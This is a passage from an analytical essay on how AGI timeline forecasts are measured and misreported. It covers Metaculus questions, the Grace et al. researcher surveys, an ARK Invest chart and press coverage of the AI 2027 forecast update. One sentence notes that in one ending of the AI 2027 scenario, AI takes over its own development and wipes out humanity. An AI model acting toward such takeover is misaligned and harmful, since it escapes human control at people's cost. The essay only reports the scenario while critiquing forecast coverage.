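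The recommendation doesn't propose a wording, but the review describes work that could help. Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten areas and score AI systems on them, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Forecasters could predict when a system will reach a particular score, and those predictions would keep their meaning even if people later changed their minds about which score counts as AGI. However, we can't use a new scale to learn what forecasters in 2020 would have predicted on it, and its tests may become outdated like those in the Metaculus questions.

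Sarma and colleagues also propose frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. These questions resolve quickly, so researchers can find out which forecasters are accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, compares people's predictions of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast was about right for AI research engineering and advanced mathematics and fairly close for computer use and software engineering. On Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, it was 20 percentage points too low.

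The error on Cybench probably arose partly because forecasters expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores. Forecasts on even a precise question about a test can therefore reflect beliefs about what companies will report as well as beliefs about AI. The results used to judge forecasts can also change, as when Epoch AI had to raise the computer-use result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its comparison.

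Short-range accuracy doesn't show how AGI forecasts have changed. To measure that change, survey teams and platforms would need to keep asking the old AGI questions alongside better new ones, long enough to compare the answers more than once.

### Whether there is anything to map onto

Some AI researchers object that AGI isn't a coherent threshold, so there is no common definition to map forecasts onto. AI can write expert-level software while failing at simple physical reasoning, and there is no agreed way to combine such uneven abilities into one measure. On this view, the gap between two definitions depends on which abilities improve first, so there is no fixed gap for analysts to measure.

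Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition such as "every task at the level of a human expert" remains coherent however uneven AI's abilities are. The unevenness makes it hard to tell how close AI is, because a system that beats people in 80% of areas may be close to meeting the definition, or the hardest work may remain. Their argument answers the claim that no definition can work, but it doesn't show how to convert between definitions.

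Forecasts that use different definitions can arguably still be compared by direction, even if their dates can't be. Sarma and colleagues rate the general move toward earlier dates as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. Their ratings cover how consistent and independent the evidence is, not whether the forecasts will be accurate. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument about its Metaculus chart. It acknowledges problems with the definition but says the fall reflects a broader pattern.

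The argument is sound if each change is measured within one definition, but forecasts that use different definitions can still move in opposite directions. The HLMI and FAOL dates did so between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so anyone who used one to infer the direction of the other would have been wrong.

Analysts can also easily return to comparing dates. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, but argue that 2030 is still far earlier than the medians of 2050 or later that were common five years before. This argument compares one unusually early forecaster with other people, who were often forecasting different events. Kokotajlo's own date for his "point of no return" was already 2030 in November 2020.

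## How forecast changes are quoted in the press and by advocates

Most people encounter AGI forecasts as a sentence in an article or a chart on social media, which leaves little room for resolution criteria or percentiles. The writer still has to choose a question, a statistic and two points in time to compare. Errors in these choices can make AGI look nearer or further away than the forecasts implied.

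### From 50 years to five

The 80,000 Hours claim that AGI went from 50 years away to five comes from a graph caption, which calls the figures Metaculus' "mean estimate", but the article's text calls the 50-year figure a median. The question it describes has four conditions, including robotics, so it must be the strong question.

The five-year figure is almost certainly a median. It fits the reading from 22 February 2025, when Metaculus showed a median of 4 April 2030, five years and one month away. Forecasters also gave a 25% chance to dates after April 2038 and a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199. We can find a lower limit for the mean by placing each portion of the probability at the earliest date it could have. In years from the day of the reading, and assuming nobody thought AGI had already arrived, that gives

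0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 5.1 + 0.233 × 13.2 + 0.017 × 174.8 ≈ 7.7.

The true mean was therefore at least 7.7 years away, and probably much more.

The graph's start date is less certain. The article dates the 50-year forecast to 2020, and the strong question opened on 23 August of that year. That is four and a half years before February 2025, which may have been rounded down to four in the caption. In the table, the forecast is assumed to have been 50 years when the question opened, and figures are rounded to the nearest half-year.

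| Last reading | Years away | Fall from 50 years | Due to elapsed time | Due to the date moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 | 7 | 43 | 4.5 | 38.5 |
| 22 February 2025 | 5 | 45 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 26 February 2026 | 7 | 43 | 5.5 | 37.5 |
| 26 October 2026 | 4 | 46 | 6 | 40 |

The claim's 50-year starting point is a bigger problem than elapsed time, which accounts for only about a tenth of the fall. Few people had forecast by then, and the question's tests later changed. A comparison from spring 2022 to February 2025 would be closer to like-for-like, because the criteria probably stayed the same. The median was mid-2057 at the start of that period and had moved 27 years earlier by the end.

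February 2025 was also an unusually low point for the strong question, and the weak question seems to have dipped around the same time. An undated copy of Metaculus' page with 1,581 forecasters, probably from the first half of 2025, shows a median of October 2026, seven months earlier than the July reading.

80,000 Hours has since updated its article's text to say the forecast has risen to 2033, though the caption still says five years. The article also calls the question's definition too strict in some ways and too lenient in others, and says that none of the forecasts it reviews "seem especially reliable".

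Writers who repeat the numbers may omit these caveats. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) starts with a "median expert estimate" of 2060 to 2070 and ends with the 2033 date from Metaculus, whose users are not necessarily experts. It also describes the fall as accelerating, although the strong question's median rose by three years between February 2025 and February 2026.

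### The chart that starts at 80 years

A widely shared chart shows the expected wait for AGI falling from about 80 years to under 10. In an article on the site AIgazine, Salis writes that forecasters put AGI about 80 years away in 2019, but does not name the forecasters or the chart's maker.

The chart almost certainly comes from the investment firm ARK Invest. A slide in its *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) has the labels 80, 50, 34, 18 and 8 years, alongside the same AI launches that Salis mentions. The slide is in a chapter credited to Brett Winton, the firm's chief futurist, and cites Metaculus data as of 3 January 2024.

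Metaculus had no AGI forecast of this kind in 2019, because the weak question opened in January 2020 and the strong one that August. ARK Invest's slide labels the 80 years a "Pre GPT-3 average". The small print describes the strong question's tests, then calls the green lines "derived estimates" based on forecasts for a weaker benchmark. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in late May 2020, so the 80 is probably an average of about four months of forecasts on the weak question, which ARK converted into estimates for the strong one. The chart's time axis starts at 2019, which may be why Salis gives that year.

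The slide doesn't include the conversion method, which matters a great deal. In early 2020 the forecast for the weak question was 2050, 30 years away, based on about 20 forecasters. An analyst could convert that to a forecast for the strong question by adding the difference between the two questions at some later time, or by multiplying by their ratio.

| When the questions are compared | Years to weak question's date | Years to strong question's date | 2020 estimate from adding the difference | 2020 estimate from multiplying by the ratio |
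|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 20.5 | 35 | About 45 years | About 51 years |
| 31 October 2022 | About 6 | About 18 | About 42 years | About 90 years |

An estimate of 80 years is therefore possible, but so is one of 45 years. Either would be ARK's estimate of how forecasters might have answered a question nobody had yet asked them.

The later labels of 34, 18 and 8 years are more reliable because they roughly match the strong question's recorded dates in spring 2022, October 2022 and mid-2023. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) also supports the 18-year figure, since it gives Metaculus' date as 2040 as of November 2022.

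The slide's first and last labels, read as calendar dates, imply a move from about 2100 to about 2032. The wait falls by 72 years, of which about four are elapsed time and another 30 come from the drop between the 80-year and 50-year labels. If the 50-year label marks the strong question's first forecasts, as the 2070 date that Sarma and colleagues give for 2020 suggests, those 30 years depend entirely on ARK's conversion. A like-for-like comparison could leave out the first part of the chart and use the two readings in The Decoder, which still show a remarkable change, with the strong question's median moving from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year.

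Salis also attributes the revisions to particular product launches, including ChatGPT's. But the strong question's date was already down to 18 years away on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than half of the fall from 34 years to eight had happened by then, much of it in the spring.

The slide extends the line into the future in two ways, one for a "well-tuned" forecast and one in case "forecast error continues". Salis describes the first as the line flattening, but on a chart of years remaining, the line keeps falling by a year every year when forecasters stop revising their date. The second extension has the same weakness as the straight line people drew through the Metaculus dates in 2023.

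ARK was using the falling estimates to promote its views well before it published this slide. According to The Deep Dive's *Another wrong call in the making* (2022), Winton posted about the declining time to AGI in May 2022. Cathie Wood, ARK's chief executive, replied that breakthroughs in AGI could raise economic growth to 30–50% a year "within 6-12 years". That range is close to the weak question's dates that spring. ARK's later slide uses the strong question, and its value for around that time puts AGI 34 years away. Wood may have been giving her own view instead of a Metaculus date. ARK sells funds that invest in new technology, so it has a commercial reason to favour early dates, but most of the chart's later values are accurate.

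### The "delayed" AI 2027 forecast

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development in 2027 and becoming superintelligent later that year. In one of its endings, AI wipes out humanity. At the end of December the authors released a new forecasting model with later dates, and news outlets reported that they had delayed their prediction.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to follow in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gave similar dates and described a delay of about three years.

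In their reply, the authors at the AI Futures Project named five outlets: the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post. They objected to three kinds of mistake:

- **False confidence.** The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident that a major AI milestone would arrive in 2027. The scenario had stressed their uncertainty several times.
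- **Mismatched statistics.** Every outlet except Inc compared the authors' old most likely year with the new model's date when all its inputs are set to their medians. The Washington Post also compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- **The wrong person's settings.** The same four outlets implied that the dates on the model's website were Kokotajlo's view. The website was using Lifland's settings by default.

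Comparing each man's medians for AGI gives the true change. The AI Futures Project treats a bare year such as 2028 as the middle of that year, and the table does the same.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| Superintelligence, as reported | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

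The Independent's "three-year" delay was therefore about right for both men, although subtracting the article's own dates for superintelligence gives seven years. The press correctly reported that both forecasters had moved to later dates, but gave many readers an exaggerated idea of how far they had moved.

The reported change for autonomous coding, from 2027 to the 2030s, was misleading too. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was already 2030 in April 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the similar Automated Coder milestone was late 2029.

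The 2034 date probably came from Lifland's settings, and it shows how far the date a model gives with median inputs can be from the model's median date. Lifland wrote that his January 2035 median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, which would put the output in mid-2036. If he meant the model's median, the newspapers' date for superintelligence was two years earlier than the model's median for AGI, even though superintelligence is more advanced than AGI.

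The AI Futures Project accepts part of the blame. It acknowledges that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website to use Kokotajlo's settings. But some of the information was available to reporters. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", which contradicts the idea of a simple delay from 2027. The newspaper presented the remark as his explanation of the December update, but the AI Futures Project dates it to November.

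The change that the newspapers reported also proved short-lived, since both men had reversed part of it by April 2026.

### Quoting one date from a survey

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gives a 50% date of 2047, and the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) gives 2116. Many writers mention only one of these dates, which can make AGI look near or far even when they quote the number correctly.

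Campanella (2024), in an essay for Project Syndicate, cites only the earlier date, writing that nearly 3,000 experts gave a 50% chance by 2047 of an AGI that can beat people at "any cognitive task". The survey's definition covered every task, including physical ones, so he describes an easier event than the one the researchers had forecast. He balances the figure with a much more sceptical view from contributors to a separate Stanford University study of AI.

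People also quote the later date, 2116, on its own. A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, used it to argue that AGI is far off. The reader did not mention that other researchers in the same survey had put a very similar event 69 years earlier.

Other numbers from the survey allow an even wider range of impressions.

| Accurate statement about the 2023 survey | Impression it gives |
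|---|---|
| Researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 | AGI could be very close |
| Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 | AGI is likely within a few decades |
| The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 | AGI is unlikely soon |
| Researchers gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116 | AGI is about a century away |

The choice of question also affects how large a change appears. HLMI makes AGI sound nearer, but the FAOL forecast moved much more between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a writer who wants to report a dramatic shift will get a much bigger number by quoting FAOL.

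Even when a source discusses both questions, readers can come away with the answer to only one. 80,000 Hours gives the HLMI date, then says that researchers gave "much longer estimates" for automating all occupations and puzzles over the gap. But the article's summary table includes only HLMI. The text also has two small errors. It defines HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than people. The survey required both, so this definition makes HLMI sound easier to achieve. The article also says researchers gave a 20% chance of automating all occupations by 2079, which is later than in Adamczewski's reanalysis, where the average curve reaches 20% in 2051. The later date may come from a different way of combining the answers.

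A similar problem arises with Metaculus, because headlines rarely have room for two questions. The Decoder announced "human-like AI by 2026", using the weak question's date, and gave the strong question's date, 2031, further down. The article also said that the strong question's date had "again" moved about 25 years, this time within a year. The weak question's date had taken three years to move 25 years, and had moved about 17 years in the most recent of the three.

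A fuller summary can still be short. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an introductory web page, explains the difference between tasks and occupations, and says that treating them as two versions of one question gives a median of 2073. It then names both Metaculus questions and gives their July 2025 medians, 2033 and 2027. It also quotes three participants in a single 2023 discussion whose medians for transformative AI were 2027, 2036 and 2073, any one of which would have made a misleading headline about what "experts" think.

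### What a fair sentence needs

It is unclear how common these errors are. The AI Futures Project listed only articles it considered wrong, so its list can't be used to estimate what share of the coverage was accurate. Someone would need to take a random sample of articles about changing AGI forecasts, check each against its source, and record whether any error made the change look larger or smaller. The sample would have to include articles by people who expect AGI soon and by people who don't.

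A fair report of a forecast change has to include the forecasters, the event, the statistic, both forecast dates and when each forecast was made. One sentence can cover all of this for the AI 2027 case: "Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030."

The date a forecast was made is easy to leave out, but it can matter as much as the forecast. In February 2023, a World Economic Forum article quoted Metaculus' forecast of 2040 and gave its date as November 2022, so readers could tell that it might be out of date. By 24 March, the median was about 2033.

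A sentence quoting a forecast change also needs to mention any change in the event or the group of forecasters. For Metaculus' strong question, that means mentioning that some of its tests have changed since 2020. For the researcher surveys, it means giving the change in two dates: "Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and from 2164 to 2116 for machines that can do every job."
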